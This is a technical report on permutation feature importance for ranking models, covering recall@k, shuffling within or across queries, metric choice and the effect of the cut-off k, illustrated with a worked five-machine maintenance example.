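# Permutation importance for ranking models: what a drop in recall@k shows about causal influence

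## Ranking models, recall@k and the shuffling test

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model depends on one of its inputs. An analyst shuffles that input's values among the rows of a dataset, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model again and measures how much its performance falls. The method dates from 2001, when a statistician used it to study random forests, and companies now use it on models that rank search results and recommendations. A common performance measure for these models is recall@k, the share of relevant items that appear in the first k places of the list.

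The shuffling test takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model, and it gives one number per input. That number is easy to overinterpret. A large drop in recall@k can suggest that the input drives the outcome, so that changing the input would change the outcome. How far the drop supports that conclusion depends on how the ranking, the measure and the shuffle work.

### From features to a ranked list

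A ranking model puts a list of candidates in order. In the traditional design, the model computes a score for each candidate from its features (the recorded facts about it), then sorts the candidates by score, highest first. *From Noise to Order* (2026), a paper on training such models for search, describes the model as a function that turns a vector of features into a single real number. In web search, the candidates are documents, and a feature might measure how well a document's words match the words in the user's query.

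In ranking, a query is one occasion for ranking, with its own list of candidates, whether or not anyone typed a search. The relevant items of a query are the candidates that the ranking should find. Search companies sometimes grade relevance on a scale (Bing's has five steps, from Perfect to Bad), but recall@k needs each candidate labeled as either relevant or not relevant.

Developers can train a ranking model to score single items accurately, to order pairs correctly, or to produce a good list as a whole. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even a model trained on whole lists scores each document without direct information about the others in the query. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property in ranking models at Pinterest, where changing the features in one row cannot change the score of another. This is usually called row-wise scoring. Some models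 lack it, such as neural networks that combine information across the candidates before scoring them. In a row-wise model, shuffling a feature changes a candidate's score only through that candidate's own new value, but its rank still depends on the other candidates' scores.

A fair evaluation also needs held-out data, meaning queries not used in training. A model can fit chance patterns in its training data, and a feature that carries such a pattern will look important only on that data. *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to the method in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, allows either kind of data but gives this as the reason to prefer held-out data.

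### Five machines at one site

Ranking is useful wherever there are more candidates than anyone can check. In *Ranking electrical feeders of the New York power grid*, Gross, Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues (2009) ranked the city's underground power feeders by susceptibility to outages. In *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating*, Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) ranked household installations in Danish district heating so that the utility could inspect those at the top.

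A small invented case of the same kind makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A company runs machines at many sites. At each site a model ranks the machines by their risk of failing, and a crew inspects the k highest. The model has two features, vibration and age, and its score is

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{vibration} + \text{age}.$$

One held-out site has five machines, of which three went on to fail:

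| Machine | Vibration | Age | Score | Rank | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 | yes |
| B | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | yes |
| C | 1.9 | 4 | 7.8 | 3 | yes |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | no |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no |

The site is the query, the five machines are its candidates, and A, B and C are its relevant items. The scoring is row-wise because each machine's score comes from its own vibration and age.

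### Recall@k

For one query, recall@k is the number of relevant items among the top k, divided by the number of relevant items in the whole list. The figure for a model is the average over queries:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{|T_k(q) \cap R_q|}{|R_q|}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries, $T_k(q)$ is the set of candidates the model places in the top k for query $q$, and $R_q$ is the set of relevant items for $q$. *KuaiSearch* (2026), which describes a dataset of shopping searches, uses this formula with clicked or purchased products as the relevant items. A query with no relevant items makes the denominator zero, so the analyst has to leave it out or state a convention for handling it.

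At the example site, the top two are A and B. A, B and C all failed, so recall@2 is 2/3. With a third inspection, the crew also reaches C, and recall@3 is 1.

No model could have done better at k = 2, because two inspections cannot find three failures. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search models, gives a more extreme example. If 500 documents are relevant to a query, a perfect top 100 has a recall@100 of only 0.2. *BEIR* addresses this with a capped version, which divides by k when k is smaller than the number of relevant items. The site's capped recall@2 is 1. This report uses the uncapped version from here on, so recall@2 at this site starts at 2/3 and can fall by at most 2/3.

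The ceiling on recall can be very low in practice. Bugajski and colleagues ranked 1,522 cases, of which 648 had a reported fault. Of the top 25 cases, 24 had reported faults, so precision@25 (the share of the top 25 that is relevant) was 96%. Recall@25 was 24/648, or 3.7%, against a ceiling of 25/648, or 3.9%. The short list was excellent by both measures. However, both depend on the labels, and Bugajski and colleagues warn that some cases without a report may contain faults that no customer reported.

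Papers differ in what they mean by "recall@k". In *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation* (2019), a query scores 1 if at least one relevant item reaches the top K and 0 otherwise. *KuaiSearch* calls that quantity hit rate instead. On the example site, the hit rate is already 1 at k = 1, while recall as defined here is 1/3, so a shuffle could make the ranking much worse without changing the hit rate.

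### The shuffling test

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the shuffling test together with the model it was meant to explain. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that classifies a case by the trees' votes. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the data that leaves some cases out. Breiman shuffled one variable among a tree's left-out cases, ran them down the tree, and repeated this for every tree and every variable. He measured a variable's importance as the percentage increase in the forest's error rate on left-out cases when that variable was shuffled.

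Breiman called the shuffling approach "only a beginning". One of his examples predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone did about as well as one trained on all sixteen. On a diabetes dataset, shuffling ranked the second variable as most important, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. But when Breiman trained new forests, adding the eighth variable to the second only reduced the error from 29.7% to 29.4%, while adding the sixth reduced it to 26.4%. He explained that the eighth variable carries some of the same information as the second. So even in these early examples, a feature that hurt accuracy more when shuffled could add less to a newly trained model.

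Breiman's version shuffled the inputs of each tree separately. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the finished model instead, so their definition fits any model whatever its internal structure. They treat the model $f$ as fixed and call the result model reliance:

$$\text{MR}(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\big)}$$

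$L$ is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. $Y$ is the outcome, $X_1$ is the feature under test, and $X_2$ is all the other features. The labels $(a)$ and $(b)$ mark two rows drawn independently. The numerator is the expected loss when a row keeps its own outcome and other features but takes $X_1$ from an unrelated row. The substituted value is an ordinary value of $X_1$ but carries no information about this row's outcome. A ratio of 2 means the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for example when a model treats a feature as raising the outcome but the feature is associated with lower outcomes.

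Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference instead of the ratio, and the difference is safer for recall@k. The example model has a recall@3 of 1, so if the loss is 1 minus recall, the denominator of the ratio is zero.

The general recipe, as scikit-learn sets it out, takes a difference and accepts any performance measure. The analyst computes the model's score $s$ on the intact data, shuffles column $j$, computes the score again, and repeats the shuffle $M$ times to average out the luck of any single one:

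$$\text{drop}_j = s - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{j,m}$$

When the score is recall@k, this is the drop in recall@k for feature $j$. Suppose one shuffle of vibration swaps the readings of A and D and leaves the rest in place. A's score falls from 11 to 3, and D's rises from 5 to 13. The crew now inspects D and B, and recall@2 for this shuffle is 1/3. The record of which machines failed does not change.

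Recall@k differs from the losses in the definition of model reliance in one respect, which is that it can't be computed for a single machine. Those losses are computed for single rows, so Fisher and colleagues can pair up rows two at a time and average over all the pairs. For recall@k, the analyst has to build complete shuffled lists and sort them again, and also has to decide whether a machine may take its new value from another site.

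The choice of measure can change the result even for the same model and dataset. In scikit-learn's example, a regression on diabetes data, four features have an average drop more than two standard deviations above zero when the measure is $R^2$ (the share of variance that the model explains). Only three do when the measure is mean absolute percentage error. According to the guide, the choice can be critical when one class is rare, as machine failures normally are.

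People now use the test mostly to find features they can remove. Arun and colleagues report that Pinterest runs it daily on its production models for this purpose. (They give the signed change in the metric, so heavy reliance appears as a negative number.) For a search model, they found three nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 features that all looked harmless to remove, both in offline tests and after retraining. The largest set failed in a live experiment with users, and Pinterest removed the set of 48.

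### One model's reliance, and the question about the world

The scikit-learn guide warns that permutation importance measures how much a particular model depends on a feature, not how well that feature could predict the outcome in its own right. A feature that hardly matters to a bad model could matter a great deal to a good one, so the guide tells users to check that the model predicts well before they compute importances.

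Models that perform equally well can differ in how much they rely on a feature. A second model for the example site might score each machine by its vibration alone. It puts A, B and C in the same three places as the original model, so its recall@2 and recall@3 are the same. Shuffling age does not affect its scores, but it can worsen the original model's ranking: if C draws age 1 and D draws age 4, D scores 6 against C's 4.8 and takes third place. The machines and their failures are the same in both cases, so the difference in reliance on age comes entirely from the models. To account for such differences, Fisher and colleagues compute the range of reliance across all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. They also distinguish model reliance from the practice of retraining without the feature and comparing losses, since that comparison involves two models and does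 not measure how much either relies on the feature.

Claims about the machines themselves need other terms. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* (Hewson and Stuart, 2025) defines association as the most general term: two variables are associated if one provides information about the other. Correlation is narrower, a linear trend in which one variable tends to rise or fall as the other rises. If very new and very old machines failed most often, age and failure would be associated but might not be correlated.

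A causal effect is the change in the outcome that would follow from setting a feature to another value in the world. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, distinguishes it from association by which groups are compared. Association compares two different groups, such as machines that vibrate strongly and machines that do not. A causal effect compares the same machines under two conditions, such as all damped and none damped. In the book's invented population of 20 people, 7 of the 13 who received a heart transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not. Transplant and death are therefore associated, but the average causal effect is zero because 10 of the 20 people would have died if all had received a transplant, and 10 if none had.

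The maintenance manager at the example site has a budget for rubber mounts and a feature-importance chart with vibration at the top. If shuffling the vibration readings lowers recall@k, would damping the vibration with rubber mounts prevent failures?

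## Which values to shuffle in a ranked list

The figure for vibration on the manager's chart depends on a choice that the chart doesn't show. The shuffle could give each machine a reading from another machine at its own site or from any machine the company owns. For some features, one method produces no drop and the other a substantial one, even with the same model and data.

### The drop as an average over permutations

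A permutation is one rearrangement of the values in a column. To define the drop, the analyst holds the model $f$ and the held-out data $D$ fixed and states a set $\Pi$ of permutations that the shuffle may use:

$$\text{drop}_j(\Pi) = R(f, D) - \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} R(f, D_j^{\pi})$$

$R$ is recall@k averaged over queries, and $D_j^{\pi}$ is the dataset after permutation $\pi$ has rearranged column $j$. Every permutation in $\Pi$ has the same weight, so the sum is the expected recall@k after drawing one at random. Arun and colleagues define the same kind of average for AUC, the probability that a relevant row outscores an irrelevant one. They use equal weights because no permitted permutation is special, and they point out that a different set of permutations can give a different average.

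Most datasets are too large for the analyst to go through every permutation, so the analyst estimates the average with the usual repeated shuffles, each drawn at random from $\Pi$. Each shuffle rearranges column $j$ and leaves the other columns, the outcomes and each candidate's query unchanged. The analyst then rescores the candidates, re-sorts every query's list and computes recall@k with the same relevant items.

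More repeats reduce random variation in the estimate without changing what it estimates. The analyst also needs a rule for ties, because shuffling can create them. For example, if machines A and E receive the two vibration readings of 1, both score 3. Some sorting software keeps tied rows in file order, and if the file lists failed machines first, recall@k comes out too high.

The five-machine site is small enough that we can calculate the average drop exactly. Its vibration readings are 5, 4, 1.9, 1 and 1, which have 120 permutations. A machine that receives the 5 or the 4 scores at least 9, and any other machine scores at most 7.8, so the crew always inspects the two machines that receive the 5 and the 4. Three of the five machines failed, so those two include 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 failures on average, and recall@2 averages 1.2/3 = 0.4. The average drop is 0.667 − 0.4 = 0.267.

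Small changes to the set of permutations can change this drop. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, draws again by default if a permutation leaves every row in place. This hardly matters for five machines, where it removes one permutation in 120, but for a list of two candidates it leaves only the swap and doubles the drop. Fisher and colleagues exclude every pairing of a row with its own value from their estimate. The nearest equivalent for the site is to allow only the 44 permutations in which no machine keeps its own reading, which gives a drop of 0.333 for vibration. In an unrestricted shuffle of $n$ rows, each row gets its own value back with probability $1/n$, so this choice matters most when lists are short.

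### Three ways to shuffle grouped rows

The outline in the scikit-learn guide shuffles a whole column at once. Ranking data come in groups, one per query, and the analyst can use the groups in at least three ways:

| Shuffle | Values a machine can receive | Link that the shuffle breaks | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | Those of any machine at any site | Between the value and both its machine and its site | The loss if readings were scrambled across the company |
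| Within query | Those of machines at its own site | Between the value and its machine | Use of the feature to tell apart machines at one site |
| Whole query | Those of one other site, moved as a set | Between a site and its own set of values | Use of the feature's level or pattern at the site as a whole |

Statisticians face the same choice when they run significance tests on grouped observations. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling observations within blocks from exchanging whole blocks while keeping the order inside each. *Multi-level block permutation* allows either or both. In one of its examples, which has three blocks of three observations, an unrestricted shuffle has 362,880 permutations, a within-block shuffle has 216, and a whole-block exchange has 6. Restricting the shuffle in a significance test keeps the false positive rate under control,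 with some loss of statistical power, whereas in an importance analysis the restriction determines what the drop in recall@k measures.

For a feature that varies between machines at a site, the within-query shuffle usually suits recall@k better, because recall@k only compares machines at the same site. Suppose the vibration sensors at one site all read 20 too high. This adds 40 to every score there, so the ranking doesn't change. An all-rows shuffle moves some of the inflated readings to other sites, where they push the machines that receive them to the top. A within-query shuffle keeps the readings at their own site, so the error still has no effect on the ranking.

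Whole-query exchange is awkward for such a feature. Vibration readings from a site with five machines can't be swapped one for one with those from a site with eight, and even two sites with the same number of machines have no natural way to pair them. Whole-query exchange works best for features that have a single value per site.

In some software, the way data is loaded determines which values are shuffled together. Captum's *Feature Permutation* documentation describes a shuffle within a batch, meaning the rows that a model processes together. The ranking system in *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026) also shuffles across an evaluation batch. This is a within-query shuffle if each batch holds one query, but closer to an all-rows shuffle if a batch mixes rows from many queries. Pinterest randomizes row order before the model processes the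 rows, so its batches are unlikely to match queries. Captum accepts a custom permutation function, which an analyst could write to keep values within their query.

### A feature that all machines at a site share

The choice of shuffle matters most for a feature that is constant within a query, such as a site's climate. In a row-wise model that simply adds a climate term to each score, the difference between two machines at the same site is

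$$\big[g(x_1) + h(c)\big] - \big[g(x_2) + h(c)\big] = g(x_1) - g(x_2),$$

where $g(x)$ is the part of the score that comes from a machine's own features and $h(c)$ is the part that comes from the climate. The climate term cancels. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, make this point about search. A feature such as the time of day has one value for the whole list, so adding a term for it cannot change the order of the results.

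An all-rows shuffle breaks the cancellation. Suppose the company adds climate to the example model:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{vibration} + \text{age} + 10 \times \text{climate},$$

with climate equal to 0 at a cool site and 1 at a hot one. The original five machines stand at a cool site. A second site is hot, and its machines F to J have the same vibration, age and failures as A to E. Recall@2 is 2/3 at both sites, with or without the climate term.

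Now the analyst shuffles climate across all ten rows, so machines at one site can end up in different climates. If D and E draw the hot value and the other three machines at their site draw the cool one, D and E score 15 and 13 while the others keep scores of 11 or less. The crew then inspects D and E, which did not fail, and recall@2 at the site is zero. Averaged over all 252 equally likely ways to assign five hot values and five cool ones, recall@2 falls from 0.667 to 0.508, a drop of 0.159. Shuffling within each site, or exchanging the two sites' climates, gives a drop of exactly zero.

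The drop of 0.159 is a true statement about the model. It is what the company would lose if a data fault assigned climates to individual machines at random. But it doesn't show that climate helps to rank the machines at any site, and an analyst who used it to choose features would keep one that the ranking can do without. (The term could still matter if the company compared scores between sites, which recall@k does not do.)

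Climate can affect a ranking if it changes the weight of another feature. Zhuang and colleagues build their ranking model this way, with list-level features setting the weights on item-level ones. For example, distance might count for more in a search for hotels than in other searches. In the running example, suppose a different model weights vibration by 2 at cool sites and by only 0.2 at hot sites:

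$$\text{score} = w(\text{climate}) \times \text{vibration} + \text{age}.$$

Suppose also that G, H and I failed at the hot site, where age is the better predictor. The model ranks H and I first there, so recall@2 is again 2/3 at both sites. If the sites exchange climates, the cool site's crew inspects C and D, and the hot site's crew inspects F and G. Each pair includes one failure, so recall@2 falls to 1/3 at both sites. Two sites have only two whole-site permutations, the exchange and the original arrangement, so the average drop is 1/6.

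The drops in recall@2 for climate are as follows:

| Model | All rows | Within site | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adds to the score | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |
| Climate changes the weight on vibration | 0.147 | 0 | 0.167 |

The all-rows shuffle causes a slightly larger drop in recall@k for the model whose rankings never depend on climate. The within-site shuffle causes no drop for either model, because it only exchanges identical values. Only the whole-site exchange correctly distinguishes the two models.

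Researchers in other fields already match the shuffle to the level at which a variable changes. *Random survival forests with multivariate longitudinal endogenous covariates* (2022) covers repeated measurements of the same people, and its importance test permutes a variable between individuals if it is fixed over time and between observations if it varies. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) uses a similar rule in a significance test, shuffling a fixed attribute between subjects and giving each subject's new value to all of that subject's time points. A site with its machines has the same structure as a subject with repeated measurements.

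### Models that score the whole list jointly

Some models score the whole list jointly instead of row by row, which can help when the right order of two candidates depends on the others. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the median, which is 5 for {2, 5, 8} and 2 for {2, 5, 1}. Replacing the 8 with a 1 reverses the correct order of 2 and 5, so a model that scores each candidate alone can't be right in both cases.

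Recommendation researchers currently use joint scoring. *OneRank* (2026) combines signals from the entire candidate set. Before ranking the items, the model in *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (2026) uses self-attention, a neural network operation that lets each item's representation depend on the others.

In a joint model, a shuffle can change a machine's score through both the machine's own new value and its neighbors' new values, so the drop combines the two effects. A within-query shuffle can also miss part of the model's reliance on a feature. For example, a joint model might give vibration less weight at sites where the average vibration is high. Shuffling readings within a site leaves that average unchanged, so the drop does not reflect the model's use of it. An all-rows shuffle changes the average, but it also produces lists unlike any in the training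 data, such as a single site with several climates, and it is hard to predict how a joint model will score them.

The analyst must also give a joint model each query's complete list, because splitting the list between batches changes the scores even without shuffling. Arun and colleagues mention a related problem with batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside a neural network. If the network recomputes the scaling from the current batch, shuffling a value in one row can change the score of every other row in that batch, including rows from other queries.

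A model's design doesn't show how much these effects matter. Li and colleagues found that their model with attention across candidates did not consistently outperform independent scoring, so access to the other candidates did not guarantee effective comparison. A direct check is to change one machine's reading and see whether the other machines' scores change.

### Masking a feature for the whole list

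*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) removes a feature from a ranking by giving every document in the list the same background value for it, instead of shuffling its values. In an additive model, this adds the same amount to every document's score, so the remaining features determine the order.

At the five-machine site, masking vibration leaves the original model with only age to rank by. C and D come first and recall@2 is 1/3, a drop of 0.333, compared with 0.267 from the within-site shuffle. The drops differ because shuffled readings still affect the score. Large readings outweigh age even when they belong to the wrong machines, so the crew does no better than if it had picked two machines at random. Ranking by age alone happens to do slightly worse than chance at this site.

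Heuss and colleagues tested their method, RankingSHAP, on an invented model that ranks job candidates. The model multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if the candidate lacks the minimum requirements, with an exception for graduates of one favored university. In one query, every candidate met the requirements, and RankingSHAP gave the requirements feature an importance close to zero. A standard method that explains each candidate's score separately still rated the feature as important, because failing the requirements would have removed most of any one candidate's score. Like climate in the additive model, the feature strongly affected every score but didn't change the order. Masking climate with another site's value is the same as a whole-site exchange.

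A RankingSHAP value still differs from a drop in recall@k. It averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other masked features, and it explains one query at a time. In their experiments, Heuss and colleagues measured how closely the masked ranking matched the model's original ranking, although their framework also allows objectives that focus on the top k. None of these objectives uses the record of which items were relevant, so a feature that makes the ranking worse could have a high RankingSHAP value and a negative drop in recall@k.

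### Features that are almost always at their default

Shuffling a feature changes little when nearly every row has the same value. In *LeAP*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe features in recommendation systems that hold a default value in more than 99% of rows. A shuffle mostly swaps one default for another, so the measured loss is small. They argue that the standard test therefore underestimates these features and leads companies to remove useful ones.

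Suppose a company has 1,000 sites with five machines each, and 50 of the machines, all at different sites, have an active alarm. Shuffling the alarm feature within each site can change the ranking at only those 50 sites. Even if recall@k fell from 1 to 0 at all 50, the average drop across the 1,000 sites would be only 0.05.

That small drop is accurate as an average over the company, but it is a poor guide to whether the company can remove the alarm feature, because the model may depend on it completely at sites with an active alarm. One remedy is to compute the drop separately for those sites. *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* includes a version of this idea that trains and scores a model only on a small, valuable part of the traffic to find features that an overall figure can hide.

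Huang and colleagues take another route. During training, their method feeds the model a blend of each feature's real and shuffled values:

$$\tilde{x} = g\,x + (1 - g)\,x'$$

Here $x$ is the real value, $x'$ is the shuffled one, and $g$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. A penalty pushes $g$ toward zero, but $g$ stays higher for a useful feature because the model predicts worse without it. The size of the penalty depends on the average distance between the real and shuffled values, so it is small for a feature that is nearly always at its default. On a search ranking model at the video company Bilibili, the method removed over 3,600 of more than 12,000 input dimensions without a loss in performance. But the method learns $g$ during training, so $g$ doesn't measure how much a fixed model's performance drops, and the result doesn't show how far recall@k would fall in a shuffling test.

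### What ML.NET shuffles and reports

The permutation importance function for ranking models in ML.NET, Microsoft's machine-learning library, performs an all-rows shuffle. Its core routine, *PermutationFeatureImportance.cs*, copies one feature's values from all the rows into a single list, shuffles the list without regard to query, and writes the values back. The ranking function in *PermutationFeatureImportanceExtensions.cs* accepts a column that identifies each row's query, but uses it only to evaluate the rankings. With the additive climate model above, it would report a drop in performance when climate is shuffled.

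The function reports changes in DCG and NDCG, but not recall@k. DCG gives relevant items more credit the higher they appear in the list, and NDCG divides DCG by the highest DCG that any ordering of the same items could have. The function subtracts the original result from the shuffled one, so reliance on a feature appears as a negative number. It shuffles each feature once by default.

Microsoft's sample program, *Dynamic\Trainers\Ranking\PermutationFeatureImportance.cs*, generates 10,000 rows in groups of five, with a relevance grade that depends twice as strongly on one feature as on the other. Over 30 shuffles, NDCG@1 changes by an average of −0.242 for the stronger feature and −0.051 for the weaker one. The program draws both features independently for every row, so the sample doesn't show what happens with a feature that the rows in a group share, such as climate. An analyst who wants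 the drop in recall@k from a within-query or whole-query shuffle has to write a separate loop.

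## How the cut-off at k shapes the drop

At the five-machine site, shuffling vibration lowers recall@2 by 0.267, and shuffling age does not lower it. If the crew had time for a third inspection, shuffling age would lower recall@3 by 0.144, with the same model and the same shuffles. Recall@k depends only on which machines are in the top k, so a shuffle changes it only by changing how many failed machines are in the top k.

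### Crossing position k

The top k has a fixed number of places, so a relevant item leaves it only when another candidate moves in. If the newcomer is also relevant, recall@k stays the same. For one shuffle of one query,

$$\text{fall in recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant items that leave the top } k \;-\; \text{relevant items that enter it}}{|R_q|}.$$

The drop is the average of this quantity over shuffles and queries. Gains and losses cancel in the average, so a feature that helps the ranking at some sites and harms it equally at others has a drop of zero.

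A shuffle can move a machine across the boundary only if it can overcome the score gap that the other features create between the machines on either side. Without the age term, the five machines score 10, 8, 3.8, 2 and 2. Ages run from 1 to 4, so age can favor one machine over another by at most 3 points. Because B is 4.2 points ahead of C, no shuffle of ages can push A or B out of the top two. Recall@2 is therefore 2/3 in all 120 permutations, and the drop for age is zero.

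C leads D and E by only 1.8 points, so third place is less secure. Whether C keeps it depends on the ages that C, D and E draw:

| Age that C draws | Permutations | C loses third place if | Permutations in which C loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 48 | never | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | D or E draws the 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 48 | D or E draws the 3 or the 4 | 40 |

In the last row, C keeps third place only if the 3 and the 4 both go to A and B, which happens in 8 of the 48 permutations. In total, C loses third place in 52 of the 120 permutations. Each time, the crew misses one of the three failures, so the drop in recall@3 is 52/120 × 1/3 = 13/90, or 0.144.

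When vibration is permuted, the machines that receive the readings of 5 and 4 still take the first two places and include 1.2 failures on average. A failed machine takes third place in 76 of the 120 permutations. Average recall@3 is therefore (1.2 + 76/120)/3 = 11/18, and the drop is 7/18, or 0.389. By this measure, age appeared irrelevant at k = 2 but is more than a third as important as vibration at k = 3.

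A zero drop at k = 2 therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use age. Shuffling age reverses an average of 1.05 of the ten pairs of machines, not counting ties, but none of these reversals changes which machines are in the top two. B sometimes overtakes A for first place, but recall@1 stays the same because both machines failed. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) defines separate groups of measures for changes in the whole order, such as the number of reversed pairs, in the set of items in the top k, and in the position of a single item. These measures compare two rankings without using relevance labels, so an analyst can use them to check whether a feature with no drop still affects the order.

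Score changes that preserve the order, such as an equal increase for every machine at a site, do not affect any of these measures. They could still matter if the company also used the scores as estimates of failure risk, for example to decide how many spare parts to buy.

### Comparing drops at different cut-offs

The full set of drops for the site, with ties broken at random, is as follows:

| k | Recall@k, intact data | Recall@k, random order | Drop for vibration | Drop for age |
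|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.389 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.194 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The drop for vibration triples between k = 1 and k = 3, then halves at k = 4, mainly because the model's advantage over a random order changes with k. A random order of $n$ machines has an average recall@k of $k/n$. The model exceeds this by 0.133 at k = 1 and by 0.4 at k = 3, and shuffling vibration removes at least 93% of the advantage at every k from 1 to 4. The larger drop at k = 3 therefore doesn't show that the model relies on vibration three times as much for its third choice as for its first.

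Dividing each drop by the model's advantage over a random order makes the cut-offs easier to compare. For age, the result is 0% at k = 1 and k = 2, 36% at k = 3 and 11% at k = 4. The ratio becomes unstable when the advantage is close to zero, so it is best read alongside the raw drop.

At k = 5 the crew inspects every machine, so shuffling a feature cannot lower recall. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the main drawback of recall@k as how easily it reaches its maximum if k is too high. This also happens at small sites within a larger dataset. At k = 3, a site with three machines contributes a drop of zero however much the model depends on a feature there, and many such sites would pull down the company's average drop.

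The drop also depends on the number of relevant items, because each one that leaves the top k lowers recall@k by $1/|R_q|$. This is 1/3 at the example site, 1 at a site with a single failure, and 0.1 at a site with ten. The average therefore gives more weight to a missed machine at a site with few failures.

Adding machines to the list changes the drop mainly when they score near the cut-off. Suppose the site had a sixth machine with vibration 1.5 and age 4, which did not fail. It would score 7, just below C, and the drop in recall@3 for age would rise from 0.144 to 0.185. If the sixth machine instead had vibration 0 and age 1, it would score 1 and could never overtake C. The drop would be 0.139, slightly below the original 0.144, because with an extra low age in the data, shuffling is less likely to give D or E a high age. The model's formula is the same in each case, so two companies with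 identical models can measure different drops because one has more machines that score near the cut-off.

### How NDCG and AUC register the same shuffle

Other metrics give weight to movements that recall@k leaves out. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle, two researchers at Google, compared several in their 2020 paper *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*. For a query with one relevant item at rank $r$ among $n$ candidates, the metrics reduce to simple functions of the rank:

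$$\text{recall@}k = \begin{cases}1 & r \le k\\ 0 & r > k\end{cases} \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{n-r}{n-1}$$

In recall@k, a relevant item counts equally anywhere in the top k and not at all below it. In NDCG, an item's contribution falls steeply near the top of the list and slowly further down, so an item in first place counts 1.58 times as much as it would in second. In AUC, the contribution falls linearly, so moving a relevant item from position 101 to 100 raises AUC as much as moving it from 2 to 1.

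The choice changes how important age looks next to vibration at the five-machine site:

| Metric | Drop for vibration | Drop for age | Age as a share of vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@2 | 0.267 | 0 | 0% |
| Recall@3 | 0.389 | 0.144 | 37% |
| NDCG, whole list | 0.164 | 0.015 | 9% |
| AUC | 0.488 | 0.083 | 17% |

Permuting age lowers NDCG slightly because C usually falls only from third place to fourth, where it still gets most of its credit. Recall@3 gives C no credit below third place.

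For a single query, the drops in recall@k at every k add up to the average number of places that the relevant items lose. Dividing that sum by the number of irrelevant items gives the drop in AUC. For age, the recall drops add up to 0.167 and there are two healthy machines, so AUC drops by 0.083. AUC therefore gives every cut-off equal weight, although in a list of 10,000 candidates, nearly all of the cut-offs are far below anything a crew or a user would reach.

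Researchers noticed that the choice of metric matters well before they applied permutation importance to ranking. Breiman's original version used the error rate, which changes only when a case's predicted class changes. In *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) proposed using AUC instead when one class is much larger than the other.

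### A reversal between metrics at Pinterest

Pinterest's data show that removing a feature can raise one metric and lower another. One of the models that Arun and colleagues tested with FORTE, the company's feature-removal system, ranks Pins (image posts) and predicts user actions, including closeups (opening a Pin) and clickthroughs (following its link).

Arun and colleagues took 189 groups of features that had looked harmless to remove when they shuffled each group alone and measured AUC for closeups. They then shuffled all 189 together on 1.5 million examples and measured the relative change in four metrics:

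| Predicted action | Change in AUC | Change in PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Closeup | +3.079% | +2.348% |
| Clickthrough | +1.996% | −3.769% |

A positive number means that shuffling improved the metric. Shuffling these features raised the model's AUC for clickthroughs but lowered its PR-AUC, so an analyst who looked only at AUC would have judged the whole set safe to remove. Arun and colleagues concluded that the model needed the features for clickthrough PR-AUC but not for the other three measures.

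PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out how it differs from AUC in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Both metrics fall when a model places irrelevant items above relevant ones. AUC gives every such mistake the same weight, whereas PR-AUC divides the weight by the share of all items that score above the relevant item, which is small near the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues proved that swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises PR-AUC more when the items have higher scores.

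The most likely explanation for the reversal is therefore that the shuffle improved the order over much of the list but worsened it near the top. For example, suppose a list of ten machines includes two that failed, at ranks 1 and 10, and a shuffle moves them to ranks 4 and 5. AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because the second machine gains more places than the first one loses. Average precision, a common estimate of PR-AUC, falls from 0.6 to 0.325. Recall@3 falls from 0.5 to 0, so a crew that can inspect only three machines finds neither failure.

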